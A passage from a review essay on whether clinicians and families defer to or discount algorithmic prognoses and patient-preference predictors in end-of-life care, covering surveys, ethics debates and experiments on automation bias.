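These answers show that the worry is widespread, but they are weak evidence that over-reliance occurs. In Darla and colleagues' survey, 79% agreed that over-reliance on AI poses risks to patients, but that is hard to disagree with because "over-reliance" already means relying too much. Only 22 of the 57 respondents had used AI in clinical practice, so most were imagining the problem. People may also expect the problem in others rather than in themselves. Many of the surgeons in Bräuner and colleagues' study thought that they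 were close to the model and that their colleagues were out of line with it.

The same surveys contain evidence for the opposing view. In Coelho and colleagues' study, 58% of respondents were concerned that families would mistrust AI, so at least some must have worried about both too much reliance and too little trust.

### Why people might discount a number

The case for discounting starts with doctors' long-observed reluctance to predict. In *Prognostication and Bioethics*, Christakis (1999) drew on years of surveys, experiments, interviews and observation to argue that doctors dread prognosis and learn to avoid it during their training. According to Christakis, they avoid both "foreseeing", or privately estimating what will happen, and "foretelling", or telling the patient. Patients want forecasts that are at once honest, accurate and optimistic, which is impossible, and an error can harm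 the patient and the doctor's reputation.

Doctors dread making predictions partly because they associate them with death and partly because they believe predictions cause outcomes. They told Christakis of three ways this could happen. A gloomy forecast might depress the patient, who then stops following the treatment. It might make the doctor neglectful, or lead the team to withdraw life support, so that the patient dies as predicted. Some doctors half-believed that a forecast could cause a death directly, even if nobody told the patient. Doctors who think like this will avoid giving forecasts if they can, and will make the ones they do give more optimistic. They seem unlikely to accept a 10% estimate from a computer and pass it straight to the family.

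But a doctor who dreads foreseeing a patient's outcome could equally be glad to have a machine do it. This seems true of the clinicians who told Krishnamurthy and colleagues that a prediction would ease their distress. Christakis's distinction between foreseeing and foretelling also suggests that both views could be partly right. A doctor might rely on the tool's forecast but still avoid sharing it with the patient, which is roughly what the Buffalo hospital group asked of its staff when it told them not to quote patients a chance of dying.

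Clinicians also trust what they know about a patient over population statistics. A nurse with 26 years' experience told Krishnamurthy and colleagues that every patient's outcome is completely different. Several of the clinicians Darla and colleagues interviewed described AI as an aid to their own reasoning, and an emergency doctor summed this up as "trust, but verify". Darla and colleagues' survey suggests this caution increases with the stakes. Three-quarters of respondents would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, compared with 44% for a critically ill patient in intensive care.

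Bräuner and colleagues describe a case in which this kind of knowledge outweighed the predicted risk. A woman had a tumour at the start of the large bowel that bled continuously, so she needed repeated transfusions. Her other illnesses, poor physical function and low haemoglobin put her in group D, which means a risk above 15% of dying within a year of surgery. Many of the team began to debate whether to operate at all, until one surgeon exclaimed, "But she is bleeding!" Most of them then changed their stance, because removing the tumour would stop the bleeding and might improve her quality of life and chance of survival.

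The surgeon's point was that the operation would remove the cause of the patient's low haemoglobin, which was already one of the reasons for her risk group. A high risk of death after surgery does not show that she would be safer without it, and the team needed that comparison to decide. The first camp can read the same case as evidence that predictions displace judgement. On this reading, the risk group led a room of specialists to doubt an operation that most of them favoured a moment later, and the discussion turned only because one surgeon was willing to speak up loudly. In a quieter team, or one without that surgeon, the doubt might have lasted.

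Stated trust also may not reliably predict behaviour. Clinicians may say they would trust AI less with the sickest patients, but with those patients they also have the least time to check it and may be least sure of their own forecast.

Many predictions have no influence because nobody looks at them. Clinicians work among many alerts, and Penn LDI warns that too many false alarms could lead them to ignore an algorithm's prompts. They may also overlook tools that they must open themselves. In 2008, researchers published the IMPACT calculator, which forecasts outcomes after traumatic brain injury. About a decade later, *The aggressiveness of neurotrauma practitioners* reported that little was known about whether and how clinicians used it, and argued that they used it too little. It also expressed the hope that the calculator could reduce nihilism, the assumption that nothing will help a badly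 injured patient. On this account, the danger is that doctors give up too early without the calculator, the reverse of the usual fear about algorithms.

Hospital trials can test whether alerts change care, but low use would not refute the view that predictions displace judgement. Dismissing an alert during a busy clinic differs from setting aside a prediction in a meeting where a family is waiting for a recommendation. A doctor who seldom opens a risk calculator may well do so only when unsure, and then rely on it heavily.

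Relatives have their own reasons to discount a forecast. Suppose a daughter has watched her father recover from two illnesses that doctors expected to kill him. She thinks of him as a fighter, and when she hears that 10 in 100 similar patients go home, she assumes he will be one of the ten. Surrogates are often more hopeful than the doctors who advise them. Some also see hope as a duty to the patient, so accepting the figure would feel like giving up on him.

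Those who think predictions displace judgement can answer that a hopeful relative still depends on the doctor to present the options. If the doctor has accepted the prediction and stopped mentioning further treatment, the relative's disbelief makes little difference. Hope may also fade over several days of meetings in which every member of staff repeats the same figure. Researchers have barely studied families who know their forecast comes from an algorithm, so both sides are extrapolating from families who heard forecasts from doctors.

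The best-known psychological argument that people discount predictions is algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in 2015, after experiments in which people who had seen a statistical model forecast became less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it outperform a human. People seem less willing to forgive a mistake by a model than the same mistake by a person. In a hospital, one patient who survives and goes home after a prediction of near-certain death could discredit a tool for years.

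Not all clinicians show this aversion. Bruun, White and colleagues (2022), in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, found that clinicians gave more weight to an algorithm's prognosis than to one from a clinician in a different profession. Aversion also depends on seeing the tool make a mistake, and decisions about life-sustaining treatment can hide mistakes. If a team withdraws a ventilator because of a forecast of death, the patient dies and the forecast appears correct, but it may have been a self-fulfilling prediction that came true because the team acted on it. Staff who always act on pessimistic forecasts will never see one fail, so their confidence in the tool could grow whether or not it is accurate.

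### What each view leads us to expect

A high rate of agreement between decisions and a tool's output fits both views, which come apart in more particular situations.

| Situation | If numbers displace judgement | If people discount numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong prediction conflicts with evidence in the chart | Many people follow the prediction | Most people follow the chart |
| A model and a colleague with equal track records give the same forecast | The model's forecast moves people more | The colleague's forecast moves people more |
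| Staff use one tool for months | They overrule it less often | They overrule it more often once they have seen it err |
| The patient is sicker and the decision more urgent | Reliance on the tool rises | Reliance on the tool falls |
| Two similar patients fall on either side of a risk-group boundary | Their treatment differs | Their treatment is much the same |

The third comparison is the easiest to misread, because staff who overrule a tool less often may have learnt that it is good. The change is evidence of deference only if they also stop overruling the tool when it is wrong. The boundary test avoids this problem. Bräuner and colleagues' model would put a patient with a 14% risk of death in group C and one with a 16% risk in group D. If surgeons offered operations to noticeably fewer patients just above the boundary than just below it, they would be responding to the label, because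 the patients barely differ.

Clinicians and families may also respond differently to the same prediction. A doctor who privately discounts a 10% forecast might still mention it to the patient's daughter, who may have no estimate of her own to compare it with.

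## The view that deferring to a prediction can be right

Some psychologists and philosophers think that letting a prediction replace one's own judgement can be a duty, though much of the dispute so far assumes it is a failing. If a model forecasts survival better than a doctor does, a doctor who insists on their own estimate exposes patients to avoidable mistakes. If an algorithm predicts a patient's choices better than the relatives can, relatives who overrule it may impose a treatment the patient would have refused. The argument about survival forecasts has much better evidence than the argument about patients' choices.

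### Statistical rules and clinical judgement

The argument about facts starts from many studies comparing experts with simple formulas. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed nearly 100 of these studies, and the formula did at least as well as the experts in virtually every one. Meehl had begun these comparisons in a 1954 book. Its 1996 preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, cites a later analysis of 136 studies, where the experts did better in no more than 5%.

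Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe a study in which three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom had since died. The pathologists scored nine features of each slide and rated the overall severity of the disease. Their severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients had lived. But a formula fitted to the nine scores of the first 100 patients modestly predicted survival among the other 93. The pathologists had recorded useful information from the slides but could not combine it into a forecast.

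Doctors' errors also tend to go in one direction, which a formula can correct. Christakis and Lamont (2000) asked 343 doctors how long 468 patients entering hospice care would live. Only 20% of the estimates were accurate, and 63% were too optimistic. After severe brain injury, doctors seem to be too pessimistic instead. *Burying our mistakes* (Graham, 2020) cites research that found this bias, and an estimate that 26% of cardiac arrest patients whose teams withdrew treatment within 72 hours would otherwise have survived. About two-thirds of those survivors would have had at worst a moderate disability, meaning that they could walk unaided but needed some help. A doctor therefore cannot correct for bias by being more pessimistic, or more optimistic, about every patient.

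Doctors also disagree with each other. In a Canadian survey that Graham describes, 455 specialists judged the same hypothetical patient with a brain injury. About a third agreed that the patient would do badly, a third disagreed and the rest were neutral. Across six Canadian trauma centres, the share of withdrawals of life-sustaining treatment that took place within three days of admission ranged from 30.4% to 92.9%. The survey is better evidence for using a formula, because every doctor judged the same case. Hospitals may differ because they treat different patients or because their staff hold different views about which lives are worth prolonging, and a better forecast would not remove either difference.

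The argument also requires the premise that doctors cannot improve on the formula by usually following it and overruling it when they see good reason. Suppose the forecast is a simple yes or no, the formula is right 80% of the time, the doctor is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 38% of all cases, with the formula right in 24% and the doctor right in 14%, so a doctor who always overrules the formula will be wrong in 63% of the disagreements. Overruling helps only if the doctor can identify the cases in which they are more likely than not to be right.

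Clinicians are sometimes right to override a prediction. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts whether someone will go to the cinema tonight, and anyone who learns that the person has just broken a leg should ignore it. The surgeon in Bräuner and colleagues' study who pointed out that the operation would stop the patient's bleeding had a similar reason to set the prediction aside. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl warn that experts who are free to make exceptions make too many. A broken leg is rare, easy to verify and almost decisive. The improved reflexes of the patient on the ventilator are less clear-cut, and a doctor who treats every such sign as an exception will soon be forecasting unaided.

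So there is a good case for deferring on factual questions to a formula that has been shown to be accurate for similar patients. Many hospital tools, including the Riyadh program and Epic's end-of-life index, have not. Graham draws a different conclusion from the evidence about doctors' errors. Because scoring systems have done poorly for individual patients with severe brain injuries, Graham would have doctors treat aggressively at first when the prognosis is uncertain and the patient's wishes are unknown. Once it becomes clear that the patient will not reach a level of recovery they would accept, Graham would have doctors presume in favour of withdrawing treatment.

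Waiting can leave a patient alive in a state they would have hated. In the first days the patient is unstable, and withdrawing treatment will probably lead to death. Later the patient may survive without the ventilator, and the family may have to wait for an infection that doctors can leave untreated. Graham accepts this and would also allow withdrawal of artificial feeding. Whether or not that is acceptable, the proposal shows that even the best forecast available on the first day may be a poor basis for an irreversible decision.

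### Whether better diagnosis means better prognosis

The formulas in the older studies were crude by current standards. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents results for MAI-DxO, a system that starts from a patient's first complaint, then asks questions and orders tests until it reaches a diagnosis. It was right in 83.2% of 304 difficult published cases, against 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference works, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. In 325 cases from emergency departments, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. These were simulations based on written records, but the gap is far larger than most in the older literature.

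These figures come from a test of diagnosis and are not evidence about prognosis. The correct diagnosis already exists when the doctor or the machine starts looking, but a patient's survival depends on events that have not happened yet, including what the doctors decide to do. If every patient in a group has a 30% chance of survival, even a perfect forecaster, who would predict death each time, will be right only 70% of the time, so no system could reach 83% for that group. The most useful prediction would be the 30% itself, and a test of diagnoses does not measure whether such probabilities are accurate.

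The cases also differ from those in which families decide about ventilators. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the emergency cases did not include patients admitted directly to "resuscitation", which apparently means intensive care, and that the study did not assess what later happened to patients. The physicians were generalists, while a family in intensive care usually hears from specialists who have examined the patient.

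Better diagnosis should improve prognosis in some cases. A patient who seems to be dying of an untreatable illness may have a treatable one, and a system that recognises the treatable illness would change both the forecast and the treatment. This is a reason to consult a diagnostic system before making a forecast, but it does not justify deferring to the forecast itself. Evidence for deferring has to come from comparing predicted outcomes with actual ones, and self-fulfilling predictions can distort that comparison.

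### The autonomy algorithm

Even with a perfect prediction of the outcome, the family must still decide how likely a good outcome has to be to justify treatment, so deferring to an algorithm about values needs a separate argument. The usual argument is that substituted judgement asks surrogates to choose as the patient would have chosen. Part of their job is therefore to predict the patient's choice, and an algorithm might do that better.

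Lamanna and Byrne (2018), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Augment Medical Decision Making?*, proposed an "autonomy algorithm" that would predict what a patient would choose. They imagine a patient who has lost their speech to brain cancer and might regain it through a risky operation. The algorithm would learn from the health records of patients who faced a similar operation but could still say what they wanted. It would then use this patient's age, marital status, earlier treatment decisions and social media activity to estimate the probability that they would choose surgery. For example, if people who "like" a right-to-die organisation on Facebook tend to prefer comfort-focused care, a "like" from this patient would raise the predicted chance that they would prefer it too. The proposal assumes that the algorithm has access to a whole population's health records and can interpret them.

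Lamanna and Byrne also describe how the algorithm could predict correctly and still go wrong. In one study of men with prostate cancer, the best predictor of a patient's treatment was the specialty of the doctor he saw. Men who saw urologists tended to have surgery, and men who saw radiation oncologists tended to have radiotherapy. An algorithm trained on these men would accurately predict the treatment a patient's doctor would have talked him into. Partly because of such cases, Lamanna and Byrne want people to weigh the output critically, and they conclude that it would be dehumanising to "defer to algorithmic outputs as a matter of course".

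Hubbard and Greenblum reject that limit in *Surrogates and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They argue that the algorithm should have sole authority over the decision for an adult patient who has not appointed anyone to decide, has left no advance directive that settles the matter, and has left enough data for the algorithm to infer their values. They leave aside patients who have never been able to decide for themselves, such as young children. Under their proposal, people could opt out in advance, and the change would come gradually, after clinical trials and with independent audits for bias.

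The usual case for letting relatives decide is that they know the patient best and are motivated to do what the patient would want. Hubbard and Greenblum say an algorithm would do better on both counts. Relatives wrongly predict the patient's wishes in about a third of cases, and they often misunderstand the patient's condition and confuse the patient's preferences with their own. Many are also anxious or depressed. An algorithm has none of these psychological weaknesses, and it would spare relatives the burden of the decision.

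The evidence that an algorithm could predict a patient's wishes better than their family is indirect. In one study, an algorithm assessed personality more accurately than a person's friends with 70 Facebook "likes", their family with 150 and their spouse with 300. Another study linked personality to preferences about end-of-life care among men with prostate cancer. Hubbard and Greenblum infer that an algorithm could probably predict treatment preferences from "likes". But the prediction becomes less accurate with each step. Suppose "likes" have a correlation of 0.5 with a personality trait and the trait has a correlation of 0.3 with wanting life support. If the trait is the only connection, "likes" have a correlation of 0.15 with wanting life support and account for about 2% of the variation in it. A spouse who judges personality less accurately may still remember what the patient said about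 life support after visiting a friend on a ventilator.

The claim about motives is also weaker than it looks, because the organisation that builds an algorithm has interests that may distort its output, even if the algorithm itself has no grief or hope of inheritance. Hubbard and Greenblum acknowledge that a company could nudge the algorithm towards expensive treatments, and propose regulation. In *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) note that surrogates in an interview study had the opposite fear, that hospitals would use such tools to limit costly care.

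### Objections to giving a prediction authority

Annoni argues in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* that even if an algorithm predicted patients' choices better than relatives can, following it would not amount to respecting the patient's autonomy, because respect involves more than delivering the "right" treatment. A simple case supports this. If a surgeon correctly guesses that a conscious patient would agree to an operation and performs it without asking, the patient has a serious complaint even though they got what they would have chosen.

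Defenders of preference prediction can reply that the surgeon ignored a choice the patient was able to make, whereas an unconscious patient cannot make a choice for anyone to ignore. Others can still keep the course of that patient's life in line with the patient's values, and an accurate prediction helps them do so. This seems a sound reason to use predictions. Annoni would not forbid the tools either, and thinks they could be justified because they honour the patient's identity and relieve surrogates.

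But the reply involves conceding that a prediction lacks the authority of a decision, which Hubbard and Greenblum need it to have. They argue that if protecting family relationships justified setting the algorithm aside, it would also justify overriding a competent patient's own decision, which is absurd. The comparison works only if a prediction of someone's choice binds others as much as the choice itself.

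Another objection concerns the evidence the algorithm uses. A woman's postcode may help to predict whether she would want a ventilator, yet she might be appalled to learn that it had affected a decision about her life. Defenders answer that the algorithm uses the postcode as evidence of her preference, not as a reason for or against treatment. If including it made her more likely to get the treatment she wanted, she would probably want it included, and if she had said beforehand that she did not want it used, her surrogate should take that wish seriously too. The P4 is also meant to meet this objection by drawing on the patient's own words and past decisions. Earp and colleagues add that a family can benefit from knowing that a grandfather would refuse treatment below a 25% chance of full mental recovery, even if nobody knows why he chose that threshold.

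Schwan raised a deeper problem for the P4, which is what it should predict. A patient who very much wants to live might still refuse a life-saving drip because of a morbid fear of needles. An accurate prediction of that choice would conflict with the patient's values. Earp and colleagues agree with Schwan that the tool should predict what the patient's deeper values favour, leaving out the influence of irrational fears, weakness of will and passing moods.

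This is a sensible target, but it makes the tool much harder to test. Earp and colleagues recommend asking healthy people what they would choose in imaginary situations and comparing their answers with the tool's predictions, but this method measures stated choices. These may be closer to a person's values than a panicked refusal would be, but someone still has to decide which choices express a patient's values and which are lapses. This is easy with needles, but much harder if a devout man has said that he wants every possible treatment and his children think he was simply afraid of death. Predicting what he "really" valued would require an assumption about whether his children are right, and the tool's users might mistake the result for a fact about him.

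Relatives may also have a claim to decide that does not depend on how well they predict the patient's wishes. They care for the patient and live with the decision, and some patients would rather have their children decide imperfectly than have a stranger or a machine decide well. Hubbard and Greenblum reply that society already limits what families may decide, such as by requiring that children learn mathematics, without destroying family life. They also say that using the algorithm would no more take away relatives' capacity to deliberate than having the spouse as surrogate takes away a cousin's today. An unlimited family right would also be hard to defend, because it would let relatives refuse a week of ventilation that would allow a young woman to recover completely, merely because they preferred to.

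The strength of the objection depends mostly on how much authority the prediction has. A hospital could show it to relatives who ask, show it to all of them, follow it unless they object, or follow it regardless. Only the last option conflicts directly with the relatives' claim, and it is the one Hubbard and Greenblum propose. They cite a survey by Wendler and colleagues as evidence that most people want an algorithm involved. Refolo and colleagues report that 78.9% of the 1,169 respondents did support using one. But most of those supporters wanted their family to receive the prediction, and only about 7% of all respondents wanted doctors to follow it over the family's objection. If people should be treated as they would have wanted, these results are a poor basis for making the algorithm's authority the default.

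Earp and colleagues would make the tool optional and leave the surrogate and the medical team responsible for the decision. They suggest that disagreeing with the prediction could prompt relatives to ask whether they are speaking for the patient or for themselves. The prediction could also help an adult child who has always obeyed a domineering parent and suddenly has to decide for that parent. The child might find it easier to take charge with the prediction's support, or might just obey the prediction instead of the parent.

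### Deferring on a moral question

Philosophers have a parallel debate about moral testimony, which means accepting a moral claim because someone else makes it. Most people see nothing odd in believing a friend about train times. But Sarah McGrath, in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), observes that it seems odd to believe an act is wrong purely because someone says so, when that person has no extra factual information. One explanation is that we expect a good person to understand why an act is right or wrong.

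Alison Hills develops this thought in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In her example, Eleanor enjoys meat but accepts a reliable friend's word that eating it is wrong. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but says she lacks moral understanding, which includes the ability to explain the reasons in her own words and apply them to a new case. Without it, Hills argues, Eleanor can do the right thing but not for the reasons that make it right.

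David Enoch argues in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that the people a decision may wrong matter more than the moral achievement of the person deciding. If someone has often misjudged whether wars were justified and has a friend who usually gets it right, Enoch thinks they should defer to the friend about the next war. He considers it self-indulgent to insist on working it out alone at a higher risk of supporting an unjust war. He accepts that the person who defers may be missing something valuable, but does not think others should bear the risk for its sake.

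In the earlier example, a daughter's father is on a ventilator, and a preference predictor gives a 70% chance that he would refuse further treatment. She cannot explain the figure, but she agrees to withdraw treatment because of it. Hills's objection has less force here than it first appears. The daughter can explain that her father's refusal would matter because it is his life. She has deferred to the predictor about what he would want, which is not the pure moral deference that puzzled McGrath.

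The daughter still does not know her father's reasons, and this causes practical problems that Enoch's charge of self-indulgence does not address. Her father might refuse treatment because he dreaded being unable to talk. If a scan the next day showed that his speech would probably recover, a daughter who knew his reason would reconsider at once. If she knew only the 70% prediction, she could not tell whether it still applied. Earp and colleagues suggest that a predictor based on a language model could cite its evidence, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live without being able to communicate. She could then judge that evidence for herself, provided that the email really contributed to the prediction.

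If the software instead displays "withdraw treatment" and she follows that without knowing why, she has deferred on the moral question itself, and both philosophers' arguments apply in full. Enoch's defence requires a reason to think the software is less likely than she is to wrong her father. Researchers could supply such a reason for the 70% figure by testing the predictor on people who can answer for themselves. It is much less clear what would count as a track record for recommendations. McGrath raised this difficulty about moral experts in a later paper, *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). We can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather, but we have no similarly independent way to check who is usually right about morality.

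Even for preference predictions, greater accuracy does not necessarily reduce the risk of wronging someone, because some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose that in 100 cases like this one, surrogates would make 32 mistakes, each time continuing treatment that the patient would have refused. The algorithm would make only 25 mistakes, but in 15 of them it would recommend withdrawing treatment that the patient wanted, and in the other 10 continuing treatment that the patient would have refused. If wrongly withdrawing treatment is three times as bad as wrongly continuing it, the surrogates' total is 32 and the algorithm's is 15 × 3 + 10 = 55. By Enoch's standard, the daughter should then trust herself over the more accurate algorithm.

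The same weighting affects what she should do with the 70%. If q is the chance that her father would refuse treatment, and wrongly withdrawing it is k times as bad as wrongly continuing it, she should agree to withdrawal only when

q > k / (1 + k).

If she thinks wrongly ending his life and wrongly continuing treatment are equally bad, a 70% chance that he would refuse is enough to stop. If she thinks wrongly ending his life is three times as bad, she needs more than 75% and should continue for now. If the screen shows only "would refuse" instead of 70%, its designers have chosen the threshold for her, probably 50%.

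## How predictions change clinicians' judgements in experiments

In experiments, clinicians generally moved their estimates towards the algorithm's prediction, even when it was wrong. Whether they also changed their decisions depended on the kind of decision.

### The same advice from an algorithm or a colleague

Bruun and colleagues recruited 283 people who work in palliative care, mostly in British hospices. They were 138 doctors, 116 nurses and 29 others, such as physiotherapists and healthcare assistants. Each participant read summaries of five real patients with advanced cancer and estimated each patient's chance of surviving the next two weeks. They then saw a second estimate of 50%, 75% or 90%, and gave a final estimate. The second estimate always came from PiPS-B14, a validated prognostic algorithm, but the researchers told only half the participants so. In the other half, they told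 doctors that it came from a nurse and everyone else that it came from a doctor.

On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.44 when they believed it came from the algorithm and 0.31 when they believed it came from a clinician. The researchers had told the algorithm group that PiPS-B14 was as accurate as a doctor or nurse, so its extra influence did not come from a claim that it was more accurate.

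This is what we would expect if people gave special authority to numbers from a machine, but the size of the weights fits the opposing view better. The best weight for two equally accurate sources is 0.5, so even the algorithm group, on average, gave the advice slightly too little weight. The weights in that group also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.36. An even spread between 0 and 1 would give 0.29, which suggests that in many answers participants came close to ignoring the algorithm or adopting its figure outright.

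The practical difference between the two groups is small. Suppose a nurse starts at 50% and then sees 90%. With the average weights, the nurse would end at about 68% if the advice came from the algorithm and 62% if it came from a doctor. Across the trial, the average estimate rose from about 65% to 69% in both groups. Some people revised upwards and others downwards, so these averages understate how much individuals changed their estimates, but Bruun and colleagues say the clinical importance of the difference between the groups is unclear.

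Professional rank does not seem to explain the result. Doctors who thought they were hearing from a nurse gave the advice 0.13 less weight than doctors who thought they were hearing from the algorithm, and nurses who thought they were hearing from a doctor showed the same gap. The algorithm also had extra influence on people with long experience. A more plausible explanation is the assurance about accuracy, which apparently only the algorithm group received. It would be sensible to give more weight to PiPS-B14, which participants knew had been tested, than to an anonymous colleague who might be a poor forecaster.

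The participants never met the patients and could not see how fast they were declining, which palliative care staff would normally want to know. The researchers also did not include deliberately wrong advice or ask what care the patients should receive. The trial shows that the label "algorithm" adds some influence, but not whether staff would follow a bad forecast or treat anyone differently because of it.

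### Estimates that moved and recommendations that did not

In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) gave 51 US oncologists three invented patients with advanced lung cancer, whose prognoses were good, intermediate and poor. The oncologists estimated how many months each patient would live, and said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care and whether they would begin advance care planning, which means discussing what care the patient would want later. They then read the same case again with one added sentence giving a prediction from a hypothetical algorithm, and answered the same questions.

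The share of accurate estimates rose from 54.9% to 75.8%, and the size of the increase depended on how the researchers worded the prediction. When the prediction gave a range of months, 82.3% of estimates were accurate, and adding a comparison with the doctor's other patients raised this to 88.2%. With the comparison alone, accuracy was 56.8%, which is unsurprising, since a doctor can't tell how many months a patient has left from knowing that the prognosis is poor relative to other patients in the practice.

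The researchers counted an estimate as accurate if it was within a third of the patient's life expectancy, which they took from a published index after updating some of its figures on the advice of five oncologists. They centred the algorithm's prediction on the same figure. For a patient with a life expectancy of 21 months, the algorithm's range was 18 to 24 months, and any answer from 14 to 28 months counted as accurate. An oncologist who copied the algorithm would therefore have been counted as accurate every time. The results are good evidence that the prediction changed the oncologists' estimates, but they cannot show that a real algorithm would make forecasts more accurate.

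After seeing the prediction, the oncologists changed only 1.3% of their recommendations on care planning and 0.7% of those on palliative care. There were 51 oncologists with three patients each, so they changed about two of 153 recommendations on care planning and one of 153 on palliative care.

Part of the explanation is a ceiling effect. Before they saw any prediction, 98% of the oncologists already recommended care planning for the patient with the poor prognosis, and 94.1% recommended palliative care, so a pessimistic prediction could not persuade many more. These rates are well above those in ordinary practice, where Parikh and colleagues report that 40% of patients with advanced cancer receive neither before they die. Doctors who know they are in a study may recommend what the guidelines say, but follow them less often in a busy clinic.

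The oncologists also barely changed their recommendations in the other two cases, and the ceiling does not explain this. For the patient with the good prognosis, only 64.7% recommended care planning and 43.1% palliative care, so there was plenty of room for change. But a doctor who sees a forecast of 30 to 40 months has no new reason to recommend either. The forecast could have led some to withdraw a recommendation, though guidelines favour both for everyone with cancer this advanced. The middle case is the most informative because 82.4% recommended planning and 72.5% palliative care, which left room for change in both directions.

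One possible reason is that few of the new estimates crossed the doctors' thresholds for starting care planning. An oncologist who starts it with anyone likely to die within three years has no reason to change the decision when an estimate falls from 30 months to 21. Another possible reason is that the oncologists had answered the same yes-or-no question moments earlier, and changing the answer would have meant contradicting themselves. Comparing doctors who saw the prediction from the start with doctors who never saw it would avoid that problem.

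The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues is less open to this objection, because two weeks separated the readings with and without AI. But it found a similar gap between the AI's large influence on the experts' estimates and its smaller effect on the conclusions that depend on them. The experts gave the AI's estimates of the share of tumour cells nearly as much weight as their own. Yet they switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold, which matters for one common DNA test, in only 67 of 560 readings.

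This offers only limited reassurance that predictions will not determine care. Most oncologists already favour care planning, whereas doctors disagree far more about when to withdraw a ventilator, so more of them may be close to the point at which a prediction would change their decision.

### Wrong predictions

The experiments with wrong predictions tested clinicians on diagnosis or measurement, so they can show whether clinicians defer on facts but not whether they defer on moral choices. A diagnosis also comes closer than a survival forecast to settling the treatment. Pneumonia, for example, is treated with antibiotics.

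*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

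If these figures are right, a tool that behaved like the biased model for more than about a fifth of patients, and like the standard model for the rest, would make diagnosis worse overall. Hospitals would struggle to notice because the tool would still help with most patients.

The researchers also showed about half the participants explanations of the model's predictions, based on the patients' chest X-rays. Regulators had recommended explanations as a safeguard, in the belief that they would let clinicians spot flaws in how a model reached its predictions. With explanations, the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. This was 2.3 points better than without them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, so at least this common kind of explanation did little to help clinicians reject bad advice.

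Time pressure did not change the 7% rate of automation bias that Rosbach and colleagues found. The experts did half their readings against a ten-second countdown and half without it, and wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 19 of the 280 readings in each condition. But the estimates in these cases were wrong by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. This comparison is fragile because there were so few cases, but across all the readings the experts also relied on the AI more when they had less time.

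More experienced experts relied on the AI less, but Bruun and colleagues found no such pattern for total years of experience. Differences between the tasks may explain this. A pathologist can look at the cells and see that an estimate is wrong, but a clinician can't yet check a forecast of whether a patient will survive the next two weeks. If so, experience would protect less against a bad survival forecast than against a bad reading of a slide.

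### When the AI withholds a prediction

One proposed remedy is to withhold a prediction when it is likely to mislead. The usual assumption is that clinicians will then decide as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three causes of respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the model's predictions, including wrong ones, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones.

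The results below cover the decisions on which the model's prediction was wrong and a few on which the researchers withheld a correct prediction to make the system less perfect.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the right treatment decision | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Gave a treatment the patient did not need | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed a treatment the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

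Withholding the prediction brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level. But clinicians missed needed treatments as often as when they saw a wrong prediction, and considerably more often than without AI. They had confirmed in advance that a withheld prediction was not evidence for or against the condition. Some may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent, or the predictions that remained on the screen may have drawn their attention to other causes.

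The increase in missed treatments was concentrated among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool at work. Their rate rose by 13 percentage points, compared with 2 points among those who had. Experience with such tools may teach people how to interpret a lack of output, although the experienced group also contained more doctors and more older clinicians. Everyone treated the patients without AI first, so tiredness or a change of pace could also account for part of the increase.

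The system was also better at abstaining than a real one would be, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction. A real system has to estimate when it is likely to be wrong, usually from its own uncertainty, and would still show some wrong predictions made with high confidence.

Staff might likewise be reassured when no mortality alert appears, even if that is only because the record lacks the information that would have triggered one. This experiment did not include decisions about end-of-life care, so it only gives a reason to test for the effect there.

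### Whether the clinician or the AI goes first

Another possible safeguard is to have clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, in which 70 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult diagnostic cases. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis first. The others wrote their own answers before consulting it, which also let the researchers measure performance without AI. The AI was a version of GPT-4, a language model several generations behind today's, instructed to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's and comment on where they differed.

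Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they consulted it second and 85% when they saw it first. The three-point difference could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who consulted it second.

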